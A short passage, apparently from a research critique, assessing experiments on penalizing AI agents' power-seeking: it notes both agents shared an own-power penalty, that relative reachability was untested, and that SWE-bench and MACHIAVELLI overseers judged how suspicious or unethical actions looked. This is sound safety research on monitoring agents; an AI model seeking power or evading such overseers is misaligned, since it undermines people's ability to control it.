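This comparison supports adjusting the weight when conditions change. It doesn't show which quantity to penalize, because both agents had the same own-power penalty and the researchers didn't test RR. The SWE-bench and MACHIAVELLI experiments don't compare the two kinds of penalty either. Their overseers judged how suspicious or unethical an action looked, without estimating what the agent could achieve or which states it could reach afterwards.
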